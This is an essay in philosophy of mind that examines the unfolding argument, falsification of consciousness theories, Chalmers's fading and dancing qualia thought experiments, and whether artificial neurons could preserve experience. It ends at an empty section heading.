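"The Unfolding Argument" concludes that causal structure theories of consciousness are either false or untestable. Suppose surgeons replace the areas of a person's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant, in which signals never loop back. The implant receives the same signals as the original areas and sends the same signals on, so the person still says they hear the rain. If they do hear it, recurrence is not needed for hearing, and theories that require it are false. If a theorist insists that the experience has gone or changed, no report could confirm it, because the person would say the same thing either way.

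Premise 2 rests on mathematical results showing that, with enough neurons, either a feedforward or a recurrent network can approximate any given input-output function as closely as one likes. Doerig and colleagues also note that both kinds of network have played Atari video games better than people. Similar scores are much weaker evidence than the mathematics, since two players can reach the same score by making different moves.

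Doerig and colleagues say the argument does not count against theories that identify consciousness with a function. Their example is global workspace theory, on which a person is conscious of information when it becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. They describe a feedforward network that makes information available in this way by copying it from layer to layer, where other networks can use it. Unfolding a workspace therefore preserves the availability that the theory identifies with consciousness.

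The unfolding argument and nshepperd's argument both rely on a substitute that leaves a person's reports unchanged. But Doerig and colleagues do not need the premise that a replaceable part does nothing, because their first conclusion is about evidence. They explain that recurrence helps a brain fit inside a skull, because a feedforward network usually needs many more neurons to do the same job. For this reason, they expect phi to be high in people who are awake, and they think it may be a useful marker of consciousness in humans without being what consciousness is.

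Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) went further in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, arguing that integrated information theory makes consciousness epiphenomenal because it separates consciousness completely from anything measurable. They also argued that the theory undermines itself, because its proponents derive it from features of their own experience, but reports of experience cannot be trusted if the theory is right.

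Unfolding alone does not establish the charge of epiphenomenalism. If a recurrent brain produces a report, its recurrent structure can be one of the causes, just as the stored bit is one of the causes of the lamp's lighting. In a feedforward brain, the same report would have different causes.

Doerig and colleagues strengthen the complaint with a stranger example. They imagine adding a recurrent device to a feedforward network, followed by more feedforward layers that exactly undo the device's effect on the signal. According to integrated information theory, the device could give the network the experience of smelling ham while the network reports seeing a cat. In that network, the content of the experience does seem to have no influence on the report. This shows that the theory allows some systems to have experiences that do not affect their reports, but not that human brains are like this.

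### Are the two networks really equivalent?

Usher (2021), in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, rejected the argument, and other critics have questioned how much the two networks have in common. One difference is how they respond to damage. The recurrent and feedforward parity circuits behave identically when intact. If the gate in the recurrent circuit breaks and always gives 0, the lamp never lights. If the first gate in the feedforward circuit breaks in the same way, the lamp lights whenever the third switch is up.

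*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* argues that feedforward versions of recurrent networks tend to diverge from the originals when somebody intervenes on them, and that they cannot repair their structure after a modification. Similarly, the lobster circuits could have nearly the same rhythm but break down differently under heat or acid.

Doerig and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They count stimulation through electrodes or magnetic pulses as another input, so a feedforward network could include the right response to each pulse. But cutting a connection changes the network itself, and its designers would have to plan for every cut that an experimenter might make. Still, the difference would show that the networks have different structures, which everyone already accepts, but not which of them is conscious.

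The networks also differ in how they handle longer tasks. With a fourth switch, the recurrent parity circuit takes one more step, while the feedforward circuit needs another gate. A brain's response to a sound can depend on years of earlier sounds, so a feedforward substitute would need to receive all of that history as input.

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a system the size of the human brain could take more than astronomical resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds. The resources needed depend on the method. A table listing the right response to every possible sequence of 300 yes-or-no inputs would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But if a network runs in steps of one millisecond, an engineer could unfold 300 milliseconds of it by building 300 copies, one for each step. This would not take astronomical resources, though it is far beyond anyone's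 abilities today.

This estimate assumes that the brain works in separate steps, as the parity circuit does. *Time consciousness* argues that this assumption is central to the controversy. Unfolding adds layers in space, but the network still receives an input at one moment and gives an output at a later one. If experience depends on how activity changes continuously over time, matching the inputs and outputs at separate moments might miss part of what experience depends on.

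Both sides may be functionalists of a kind. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory allow non-biological systems to be conscious if their networks have the right abstract structure. On this reading, the dispute is about how finely to describe a function. Doerig and colleagues describe it coarsely enough that the recurrent and feedforward networks have the same function, whereas their opponents include the network's structure in the description.

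*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes two groups of theories of consciousness. On the first, preserving a system's algorithm preserves its consciousness, while on the second, its physical cause-and-effect structure must be preserved. Recurrent processing theory fits either group, depending on whether "recurrence" means a step in the algorithm or physical parts affecting one another.

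The distinction matters for whole brain emulation. An ordinary computer can run a recurrent algorithm even if its chips are not connected like the neurons it simulates. Yudkowsky's criterion treats a simulated synapse as a part that can match a real one. A proponent of integrated information theory would instead examine the computer's physical parts. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* concludes that a digital computer might do everything a conscious person does without having any experience like ours.

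### A problem for almost every theory

Kleiner and Hoel argue in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) that Doerig and colleagues found a general problem and blamed particular theories for it. To test a theory of consciousness, an experimenter uses the theory to predict a person's experience from internal data, such as a brain scan, and separately infers the experience from the person's reports or other behaviour.

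Kleiner and Hoel write pred(o) for the set of experiences that the theory allows, given a dataset o, and inf(o) for the experience that the experimenter infers. The theory fails the test if

inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

which means that the inferred experience is not among those the theory allows.

A substitution, in their sense, replaces one system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. Because the reports are the same, the experimenter infers the same experience in both cases. The theory's two predictions have no experience in common, so the inferred experience can match at most one of them. With the auditory implant, for example, the experimenter infers that the person hears rain both before and after the operation, but a theory that requires recurrence for hearing predicts silence afterwards.

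One such disagreement might only mean that the experimenter drew the wrong inference, so Kleiner and Hoel ask when a substitution exists for every possible report. They prove that one does if the two kinds of data are independent, meaning that any internal data could accompany any report, and the theory's predictions are not all the same. In that case, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is false. Their examples of possible substitutes include general-purpose computers and neural networks with different hidden layers.

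Making the data strictly dependent does not help. If a theory predicts experience only from information that the person can report, its predictions will agree with the reports whatever happens in the experiment, so the experiment cannot test it. Kleiner and Hoel say this arguably applies to global workspace theory, which Doerig and colleagues had considered safe from their own argument.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, and whether it holds depends on which systems we include. Almost any internal activity might accompany a given report across all possible machines, but the range is narrower in ordinary human brains. The brain activity of someone in a deep coma, for example, never accompanies fluent speech. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) traces the difficulty for causal structure theories to the lack of any necessary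 link between particular behaviour and the physical process that supposedly generates consciousness, but such a link may still be reliable in people.

Kleiner and Hoel reject testing theories only on humans, because the behaviour of octopuses, for instance, would then be no evidence of whether they are conscious. They also expect that substitutions may exist within human brains, particularly if experimenters use magnetic stimulation to change internal activity without changing reports. Researchers could give every report some weight, but less weight the less the system producing it resembles a human brain. This would weaken the argument against recurrence that relies on an imaginary feedforward brain, but it would also make it harder to learn anything about consciousness in such a brain.

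Kidneys do not raise this difficulty, because doctors can measure the urea in a patient's blood regardless of what removed it. The first successful dialysis session would refute a theory that only nephrons can clean blood. Kleiner and Hoel make a similar comparison with temperature, which scientists can both measure with a thermometer and predict from the motion of molecules. For experience, reports take the place of the thermometer, but they come from the same physical system as the internal data, and nobody has a separate instrument to check them.

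### When can we ignore the lower level?

A coarse description treats many different physical states as one. In an electronic version of the parity circuit, a wire at 2.9 volts and a wire at 3.1 volts might both count as 1. This is safe if the next gate responds to both in the same way. Let *s* and *s′* be two detailed states of a system, *F*(*s*) the detailed state that follows *s*, and *c*(*s*) the coarse description of *s*. We can predict the next coarse state without any lower-level detail if the following always holds:

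if *c*(*s*) = *c*(*s′*), then *c*(*F*(*s*)) = *c*(*F*(*s′*))

The coarse description is then causally closed. If a voltage falls so low that the next gate sometimes reads it as 0 and sometimes as 1, the description is no longer closed, and we need to know the voltage itself.

*Is the mind a program?*, an essay published on LessWrong, argues that a practical computer simulation can recreate the experience of a particular brain only if its description of the brain is simple enough to run, causally closed, and detailed enough to specify the experience. The essay argues that the brain probably has no such description, because chemical processes below the level of firing neurons affect when neurons fire. Including these processes would restore closure but make the description too complex to run.

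Readers of the essay replied that perfect closure is impossible for almost any interesting system. One had a laptop with a wiring fault that would not appear in any abstract description of its software. Another thought that the brain might have enough redundancy to compute basically the same functions even if a few neurons fired differently. The author agreed that closure comes in degrees. How much closure is enough depends on the output, since delaying one nerve impulse by a millisecond may not change what the person says.

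A closed description can also leave out things we want to know. Suppose somebody builds the parity circuit from water pipes and valves, with high pressure for 1 and low pressure for 0. The same description in bits is closed for both the electronic and hydraulic circuits and correctly predicts when each lamp will light. But it does not specify whether electric current flows through the gates. Current flows in the electronic gates, where it helps determine whether the lamp lights, but not in the hydraulic ones.

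Similarly, a closed description of synapses would let us predict what an emulated person would say, but it might leave out something that experience depends on. Functionalists who choose the level of synapses expect experience to be like parity, which both circuits compute, but Juno_Watt thought experience might be more like the current.

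## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Philosophers have tried to settle whether experience depends on what a brain is made of by imagining a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time. Because the replacement is gradual, people on both sides of the question have to say what someone with a partly artificial brain would experience. If they compared only a brain and a finished silicon copy, each side could simply assert its own view of the copy.

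### Where the thought experiment came from

The idea of replacing a brain neuron by neuron grew out of a dispute about computers. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that no program is by itself enough for thinking, and that a machine could think only if it had causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. *The 'causal power' of machines* (Pylyshyn, 1980), a commentary in the same journal, was one of the early discussions of replacing neurons.

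Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, addressed people who, like Searle, think that the mind is physical but that functionalism attributes experience to things that plainly lack it, such as a copy of a brain made of water pipes. Cuda asked them to imagine homunculi, tiny people who know a great deal about neurophysiology and carry devices for reading and changing the states of neurons. Over a series of operations, homunculi take over from the neurons of a man called Fred. Anyone who thinks that Fred ends up without experience needs to explain when he lost it.

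Searle gave his own versions in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), with silicon chips in place of homunculi. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, quotes one in which the patient's experience shrinks while the patient's behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that everything is going dark, but hears a voice, the patient's own, calmly reporting a red object. In another version the patient slowly becomes paralysed. Chalmers sets this aside because chips that cause paralysis have not done the neurons' work. (Whether any chip could do all of it is a separate question.)

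### Fading qualia

Chalmers used the thought experiment to defend the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience. A description of a system's functional organisation lists the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs, but not what the parts are made of. The description is fine-grained if it is detailed enough to settle everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons probably is. Two systems are functional duplicates if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states.

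The principle concerns what the laws of nature allow. Chalmers accepts that we can coherently imagine a duplicate without experience, just as we can imagine a world in which Einstein's theory is false. His argument that no such duplicate could actually exist goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a person called Dave has a silicon duplicate, Robot, which has no experience.
2. A series of systems connects Dave to Robot. In the first, a chip does the work of one neuron, with tiny devices to convert the signals it receives and sends. Later, chips replace whole groups of neighbouring neurons and can signal to one another directly. In the last system, no neurons are left.
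3. All these systems have the same organisation, so they all say and do what Dave would.
4. Somewhere along the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades.
5. It does not disappear suddenly.
6. It does not fade.
7. So the supposition was wrong, and Robot has experience.

If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could end all of Dave's visual experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. A surgeon could repeat the procedure inside that neuron until swapping a few molecules removed or restored the experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

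Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez replied in 2024 that a sudden loss would not need one. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes their example, in which H is how vivid an experience is and L corresponds to the number of active neurons:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness stays steady when the right-hand side is zero. If L is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As L falls to −¼ (the scale allows negative values), this level falls to about 0.71. Below −¼, the only steady value is zero, so losing one more neuron can end a fairly vivid experience if it pushes L below that point.

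Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. Also, H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0, however quickly it falls. During that time, the person's experience has faded but their reports have not, which is what the sixth premise is meant to rule out.

To defend that premise, Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Where Dave would see bright red and yellow uniforms, Joe sees something like pale pink and murky brown. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and he feels only the mildest twinge where Dave would have a throbbing headache. Yet Joe exclaims about the brilliant colours and complains about the noise. If making a judgement is a matter of how a system functions, he also judges that his experience is vivid.

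Joe is conscious and rational and functions exactly as Dave does, but he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this implausible because conscious beings can generally judge their own experience correctly unless they are distracted or irrational. Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when people fall asleep, but then their functioning changes too, and they do not usually claim to be wide awake.

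Searle's patient knows that something is wrong, and so avoids Joe's mistake, but cannot say so. But Chalmers points out that a belief such as "I'm going blind" has to correspond to something in the patient's brain. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced would have done, so nothing is left that could be the patient's horror or wish to cry out. This is a good reply, and an identity theorist can accept it, because the identity theory does not imply that beliefs are independent of the brain.

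Chalmers allows that experience might fade by degrees as neurons are replaced, but he objects to what people partway through the replacement would then be like. His argument resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. However, he does not claim that replacing one neuron can never make a difference to whether someone is conscious.

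### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experience, it might see blue where Dave sees red. The people in between might see shades of purple, and they would still be right about how vivid their colours were and how many they could tell apart. Chalmers therefore needs another argument to show that Robot's experience is the same as Dave's.

Suppose that Dave sees red and Robot sees blue when they look at the same apple, and that we divide the series between them into ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn red into blue, so at least one step must change the experience enough for a person who had both experiences to notice the difference. For simplicity, suppose this is the step from Dave to Bill, who are alike except that Bill has a silicon circuit where Dave has a small region of neurons.

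Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's circuit in Dave's head as a backup, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the chips to the rest of the brain. Dave sees red when the neurons are connected, but when the chips are connected he is just like Bill except for some idle neurons, so he sees blue. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the apple's colour "dance" between red and blue.

But the rest of Dave's brain receives the same signals either way. He does not flinch, say that anything odd has happened, or form any new belief about the apple, even if he is staring at it with full attention. Chalmers finds this failure to notice even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes, because the change is so abrupt and large.

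The replaced region has to be fairly small. If it were half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have nothing to compare the new colour with. The argument also doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice, or changes at the edge of vision where Dave is not paying attention. Chalmers replies that it would be strange if these were the only changes possible.

He adds that the molecules in our brains are changing all the time without affecting how our neurons function. If experience depended on such details, the colours we experience might be switching back and forth now. An identity theorist could answer that a theory may tie red to one kind of chemical process without tying it to particular molecules, just as a nephron remains a nephron while its molecules are replaced. This answer would be more convincing if someone had identified the process.

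Chalmers says that surgeons could in principle do the experiment on him, and that we already know he would report a steady red and become more convinced that he was right. But he would say this whether or not the colour had changed. Both hypotheses predict the same result, so it should not change the odds between them, as with the engineers whose substitute was equally likely to work either way.

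Chalmers originally thought that dancing qualia was the stronger argument. According to Mogensen, Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010 and now puts more weight on fading qualia.

### The premise that the dialysis comparison affects

Neither of Chalmers's arguments relies on nshepperd's inference from "replaceable" to "idle", so pointing out that nephrons are not idle in kidneys refutes neither. Chalmers can agree that every neuron was working until the surgeon removed it, just as the nephrons were. He finds it implausible that a rational person could be badly wrong about their own experience, and his arguments rely on that instead.

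The comparison does affect his reason for trusting Joe's judgements. To see how, imagine replacing a person's nephrons one at a time with microscopic filters, each of which provides exactly as much clearance as the nephron it replaces. Two kidneys have about two million nephrons. On the scale where normal clearance is 100, after *k* replacements,

nephrons' contribution = 100 × (1 − k/2,000,000)

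filters' contribution = 100 × k/2,000,000

and the total is always 100. The nephrons' contribution fades smoothly to nothing, although clearance never changes.

Suppose a doctor's gauge measures clearance and labels the result "nephron function". The label is accurate for people without filters, because nephrons are their only source of clearance. Halfway through the replacements, the gauge still reads 100, but the nephrons provide only 50. The gauge is measuring clearance correctly, but the label is now wrong because the filters also clear the blood.

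An identity theorist can say the same about Joe. In an ordinary brain, experience helps cause people's judgements about it, so the judgements are usually right. In Joe, chips have taken over part of that causal role, and their designers made sure his judgements would stay the same. All the evidence that people judge their experience accurately comes from people without chips, so we can infer little from it about someone whose judgements have partly different causes.

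Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering whom Chalmers's argument is supposed to persuade. It is meant for people who suspect that Robot has no experience despite its claims. A system with only one neuron left says the same things as Robot, so they should doubt that system too. One could extend trust forward from Dave or distrust back from Robot to the systems in between, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer either.

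He also explains how the mistake could come about. People might introspect through a module that checks signals from the brain's visual area to detect whether a red experience is occurring. A silicon visual area with no such experience would still send the same signals that neurons would have sent. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, had used the same model against the dancing qualia argument. If the signals from the back of the brain to the front are identical, it is not absurd that people could miss a change at the back when they introspect. Similarly, someone with good eyesight could not identify a red tree as red if a device turned all the light from the tree green before it reached them.

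Schwitzgebel calls this a cartoon of how introspection works. If the experience itself were in the module, for example, surgeons would have to replace the module to change the experience. He thinks the person might then have no concept or memory that could register the difference. We already miss slight changes in a shade of maroon between blinks, though a change from red to blue would be far larger.

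None of this shows that experience would fade. Schwitzgebel thinks that functional duplicates probably are conscious, because it would be surprising luck if humans, out of all the intelligent species there may be, had just the right material. Chalmers can also argue that it is simpler to suppose that experience and judgement always go together than that they separate when the material changes. That is some reason to agree with him, but a weaker one than his original reason, which was that people have been observed to judge their experience well. It would also be simpler if everything that cleaned blood did so the way a kidney does, but dialysis machines do it differently.

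### Patients who do not notice a loss

Patients with anosognosia are unaware of a deficit they have. In one form, called Anton syndrome, people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why an unnoticed loss of vision is harder to accept in Joe than in these real patients.

Chalmers replies that the patients' ways of forming beliefs are damaged. They confabulate, giving false accounts that they believe, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. So anosognosia disproves the claim that nobody could fail to notice such a loss, but not the narrower claim that a rational person with no cognitive impairment would notice. (Even the first result assumes that the patients have no visual experience. Chalmers says only that they probably have none.)

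The patients also differ from Joe in what they can do. Someone who is blind from brain damage cannot reliably tell a red card from a green one, whatever they say about their sight. Joe can, because his chips still process the difference. Brain damage changes a person's functional organisation, which in Joe's case stays the same by definition, so anosognosia is not an example of experience disappearing while the rest of the mind works as before.

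This difference only partly favours Chalmers. A blind patient who reasons normally can notice the loss because the patient fails simple tests and walks into furniture. Joe has no such evidence, because he passes every test and every signal from his silicon visual area indicates that nothing has changed. People who notice that they have gone blind have lost a function as well as an experience, so their cases do not show that anyone would notice losing the experience alone.

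Philosophers also dispute whether Joe is unimpaired. Chalmers says that Joe's mind works as well as the original person's because it is organised in the same way. Ned Block, a philosopher who favours a biological theory of consciousness, objects that, in a natural sense, Joe's introspection is failing completely. He says that defining a healthy mind purely by its organisation would assume what Chalmers is trying to prove. Mogensen finds this objection understandable and thinks that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. But he would not be surprised if somebody repaired the argument, since something very odd does seem to be happening to Joe.

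### Could the boundary be vague?

Mogensen offers a reply that does not require Joe to be wrong about his experience. He assumes, for the sake of argument, a biological theory on which Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity across his brain, much as water is liquid H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern stays the same, without getting dimmer or simpler, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is *brain* activity.

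He compares the case to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, it may be unclear whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he never has a pale one instead.

Suppose a brain has ten neurons, and reasonable people could require at least four, five, six or seven of them to be biological before counting its activity as brain activity.

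| Biological neurons left | Standards on which it is brain activity | Does the experience occur? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | Unclear |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | Unclear |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | Unclear |
| 0 to 3 | 0 of 4 | No |

On one theory of vagueness, a statement is true only if it holds on every reasonable standard, and a statement that holds on more of them can be closer to the truth. The claim that vivid experience is present then becomes gradually less true as the surgeon works. No particular operation ends the experience, because the operation that counts as ending it differs from standard to standard. Experience therefore neither disappears at a definite point nor fades by becoming pink and muffled.

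Joe may still claim that he is definitely conscious when it is unclear whether he is. Mogensen does not think this is a serious problem. Anyone who takes the first premise seriously already accepts that Robot makes false claims of this kind, and nobody has studied how accurately borderline cases report on themselves.

However, on each standard, there is some operation at which a vivid experience stops. Some philosophers also believe that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover, in which case one operation really does end Dave's experience. To show that this is less strange than it sounds, Mogensen imagines writing the same sentence about someone's bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until there is no legible sentence left. In the same way, the physical basis of an experience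 might deteriorate while the experience continued to present bright colours, until it presented nothing. Joe would be right about the colours for as long as he had any experience.

The case is harder for a biological theory if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. The theory seems to imply that Joe would then hear the crowd but see nothing, so he would be badly wrong when he praised the uniforms. Mogensen avoids this by assuming that conscious brain activity is holistic. The neurons that process sound produce an experience of sound only as part of a conscious pattern that extends across the brain. Whether Joe consciously hears therefore depends on whether the whole pattern is conscious. Ordinary blind people can hear because their brains have a complete biological pattern that happens to contain no visual information.

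Holism has the strange consequence that replacing Joe's visual neurons could make it unclear whether he has a headache, even if the surgeon never touched the neurons that process pain. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) called the reliance on holism the greatest weakness of the reply and admitted to going back and forth on whether to believe it.

Chalmers cannot easily object, because he accepts a form of holism himself, with some caveats. Others reject holism because they think that activity within the visual areas is enough for visual experience, as recurrent processing theory holds. If they are right, even healthy people can have experiences that they cannot accurately report, because this activity need not reach the parts of the brain involved in reporting it. That possibility also casts doubt on Chalmers's premise about introspection. Mogensen allows that it may be possible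 to reject holism without relying on this view, since the philosopher Geoffrey Lee argues against holism on other grounds.

The claim that consciousness has vague boundaries is controversial too. Some philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think that a being is either conscious or not. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary is hard to believe in because animals evolved from single cells by small steps. He adds that what counts as brain activity is plainly vague, so anyone who insists that consciousness has a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false.

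### Does the comparison favour functionalism?

A functionalist might welcome the comparison with dialysis. A dialysis machine cleans blood rather than imitating the process, because it removes real urea from the patient's body. If experience is like cleaning in this respect, a silicon brain that does the same work as a biological one really has experience.

The objection is correct that the kidney comparison gives us no reason to think that the substrate matters. The comparison doesn't show whether experience is more like a nephron, which a dialysis machine lacks, or more like cleaning the blood, which the machine does. But on either view, the fact that a part can be replaced doesn't show that the original did nothing.

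A working substitute also does not show that it provides everything the original did. A machine that cleans blood perfectly may still not make calcitriol, as a kidney does. A functionalist therefore has to show that experience comes with the functions the chips preserve, and is not left out as calcitriol is.

Searle would compare a simulated brain to a computer model of a kidney, not to a dialysis machine. The model can calculate the level of urea in a patient's blood from minute to minute, but it doesn't remove any urea. Similarly, he thought a system of water pipes could reproduce the firing pattern of a brain's neurons and still lack the brain's power to produce mental states.

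Unlike the computer model, the chips in Joe's head exchange signals with living neurons and help to move his mouth when he speaks. They do the work of the original neurons in producing speech, as a dialysis machine does the work of a kidney. Whether they also do that work in producing experience depends on which causal powers experience requires. We know that a substitute for a kidney needs the power to remove urea, but nobody has identified the corresponding power in a brain.

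Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, allowed that, for all we know, somebody might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. So he could have accepted that Robot has experience, but he would have denied that its organisation alone guaranteed this.

Chalmers does think that organisation is enough, even if homunculi replace the chips, as in Cuda's story. The homunculi could then gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until a single homunculus was doing everything with marks on paper. Chalmers accepts that if the marks preserved the brain's causal organisation, the system as a whole would have Dave's experience of the basketball game, although the homunculus need not. To those who find this incredible, he replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, which seems just as incredible.

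## What an artificial neuron could leave out

In Chalmers's thought experiment, a surgeon replaces neurons with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons would. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that anyone could make such a chip, because neurons do much more than pass electrical impulses to one another. Others think that even a perfect chip might leave out something that experience needs. People often raise the two worries together, but the difficulty of making a chip is not evidence that experience needs more than the chip would provide.

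### Two ways a process could matter

Suppose a chemical process, X, occurs in neurons. X makes a functional contribution if it affects how neurons respond to their inputs, now or later. If it does, an artificial neuron has to reproduce those effects, but it may be able to do so without X, just as a dialysis machine keeps sodium in the blood without a tubule's pumps.

X makes a non-functional contribution if experience also depends on X in some way other than through its effect on neurons' responses. Replacing X could then change or remove a person's experience even if the replacement had the same effect on those responses.

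Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, uses this distinction to separate two similar-sounding views. Ned Block holds that experience needs a non-functional contribution from biology. The philosopher Rosa Cao holds that biology is necessary only because it makes a functional contribution that nothing else can make.

A process that made both contributions would affect experience by two routes:

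X → neurons' responses → experience

X → experience

An experimenter who interferes with X and finds that experience has changed does not know whether X affected experience directly or by changing how neurons respond. To find a direct effect, in Woodward's terms, the experimenter would have to change X while holding the neurons' responses fixed. But a person whose neurons all respond as before will also say the same things as before, and so would not report any change in experience.

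*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), describes Nick Lane's proposal that mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, produce surprisingly strong electromagnetic fields. Lane argues that these fields may influence synapses and the firing of neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate them. If Lane is right, the fields make a functional contribution by influencing firing. Anaesthesia cannot show that they do anything more, because it also changes how neurons respond.

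The same question came up in the comments on *Does consciousness require biology*, a 2025 blog essay by a functionalist. One reader suggested that neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, might play a key role in consciousness, since psychedelic drugs with similar structures can dramatically alter perception. The essayist replied that these drugs change how likely the receiving neurons are to fire, and saw no reason why another mechanism with the same effects on firing should not have the same effects overall. The drugs' effects don't settle the disagreement, because the drugs alter the chemistry and the firing together.

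### What a neuron responds to

The functional contributions are easier to find. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) collects evidence that the brain relies on many kinds of activity besides all-or-nothing impulses.

An artificial neuron could leave out precise timing. Cao notes that many mental states can do their job only if they keep pace with other processes or with events in the world. Ducking, for example, helps someone avoid a ball only if they do it before the ball arrives. A chip that gave the right response too late would therefore lack part of the neuron's function. A description of the brain as a computer program can easily miss this because, as Seth points out, computation in Turing's standard sense depends on the order of the steps, not on how long they take.

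It is also unclear which part of a neuron a chip should match. Neurons receive signals through branches called dendrites. According to Cao, a dendrite can produce a local impulse that releases neurotransmitter nearby but rarely affects the rest of the cell. Someone who recorded only the impulses leaving the neuron would miss this local impulse.

Some chemical messengers reach neurons without travelling along connections. Nitric oxide diffuses through cell membranes, so it can enter a neuron anywhere on its surface. Seth, drawing on Cao, argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Dopamine and noradrenaline, which adjust how neurons respond to other signals, also act over large areas.

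The number of points needed to track the concentration of nitric oxide in a brain depends on the level of detail. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, so points one micrometre apart would number about 1.2 × 10¹⁵. Points ten micrometres apart would number about 1.2 × 10¹², a thousand times fewer. Whether the coarser grid would be enough depends on how sharply the concentration varies and how sensitive neurons are to the variation. Both have to be determined by experiment, because they cannot be inferred merely from the fact that nitric oxide diffuses.

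Neurons also depend on other cells. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help to regulate synapses and can release the neurotransmitter glutamate. Cao cites experiments on slices of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, which suggest that this glutamate affects the activity of neurons. She warns against relying on slices alone, because neurons in them often oscillate in ways that researchers rarely see in a living animal. Stronger evidence comes from living fruit flies, in which astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. A surgeon who replaced only the neurons would need chips that could respond to astrocytes and send them the right signals in return.

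A chip has its own power supply, but a neuron's metabolism does more than provide energy. ATP, the molecule in which cells carry energy, is also a signal between neurons and from astrocytes. Seth describes a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that neurons fire some of their impulses to protect themselves from a build-up of reactive oxygen species, which are damaging chemicals. He concludes that we cannot separate a neuron's firing from its metabolism.

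A chip would not accumulate these chemicals, so it would not need to fire to protect itself. But a neuron's protective impulses also reach other neurons, which may respond to them. To leave the rest of the brain undisturbed, the chip would have to fire when the original neuron would have been under chemical stress. Its designers would need to include a variable that rose and fell as that stress would have. This makes the chip harder to design, but it does not show that only a living cell could do the job.

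### Brain waves in flies

Godfrey-Smith emphasizes electrical activity that spreads across many neurons at once. This includes the waves that doctors record from the scalp, which depend largely on movements of ions (charged atoms) that are too weak to make a neuron fire. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on the combination of these large-scale patterns and signals between particular neurons.

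Some of his evidence comes from experiments on fruit flies in Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. In one, researchers moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded two kinds of brain wave. The faster kind, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, depended on the shape and on whether the fly had associated it with a reward. It was much weaker in a sleep-like state. The slower kind did not depend on shape or reward, and the sleep-like state did not reduce it in the same way.

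A later experiment used two objects that flickered at different rates, so that researchers could tell from a fly's brain activity which one it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers linked the smaller object with reward, by using light to activate a reward circuit in the brain, the fly became more likely to attend to it, and the timing of the fast waves locked on to its flicker.

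This is good evidence that the waves accompany attention, but weaker evidence that they help produce it, because the researchers intervened on the reward circuit and not on the waves. The waves could accompany attention without contributing to it, as the sound of the heartbeat accompanies circulation. Even if they help a fly attend, that is a functional contribution, and we would need another reason to think that experience depends on the waves themselves.

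A person's experience at any moment includes what they are attending to, a background, a sense of their body, and a mood, all of which affect how the whole feels. Godfrey-Smith thinks a brain-wide pattern that every sense can disturb would naturally explain this. Block points out that electric lights and other modern devices expose us to flicker all the time, which might well affect our brain waves. He asks why, if the waves matter so much, the flicker doesn't have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

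### Could anything else do the work?

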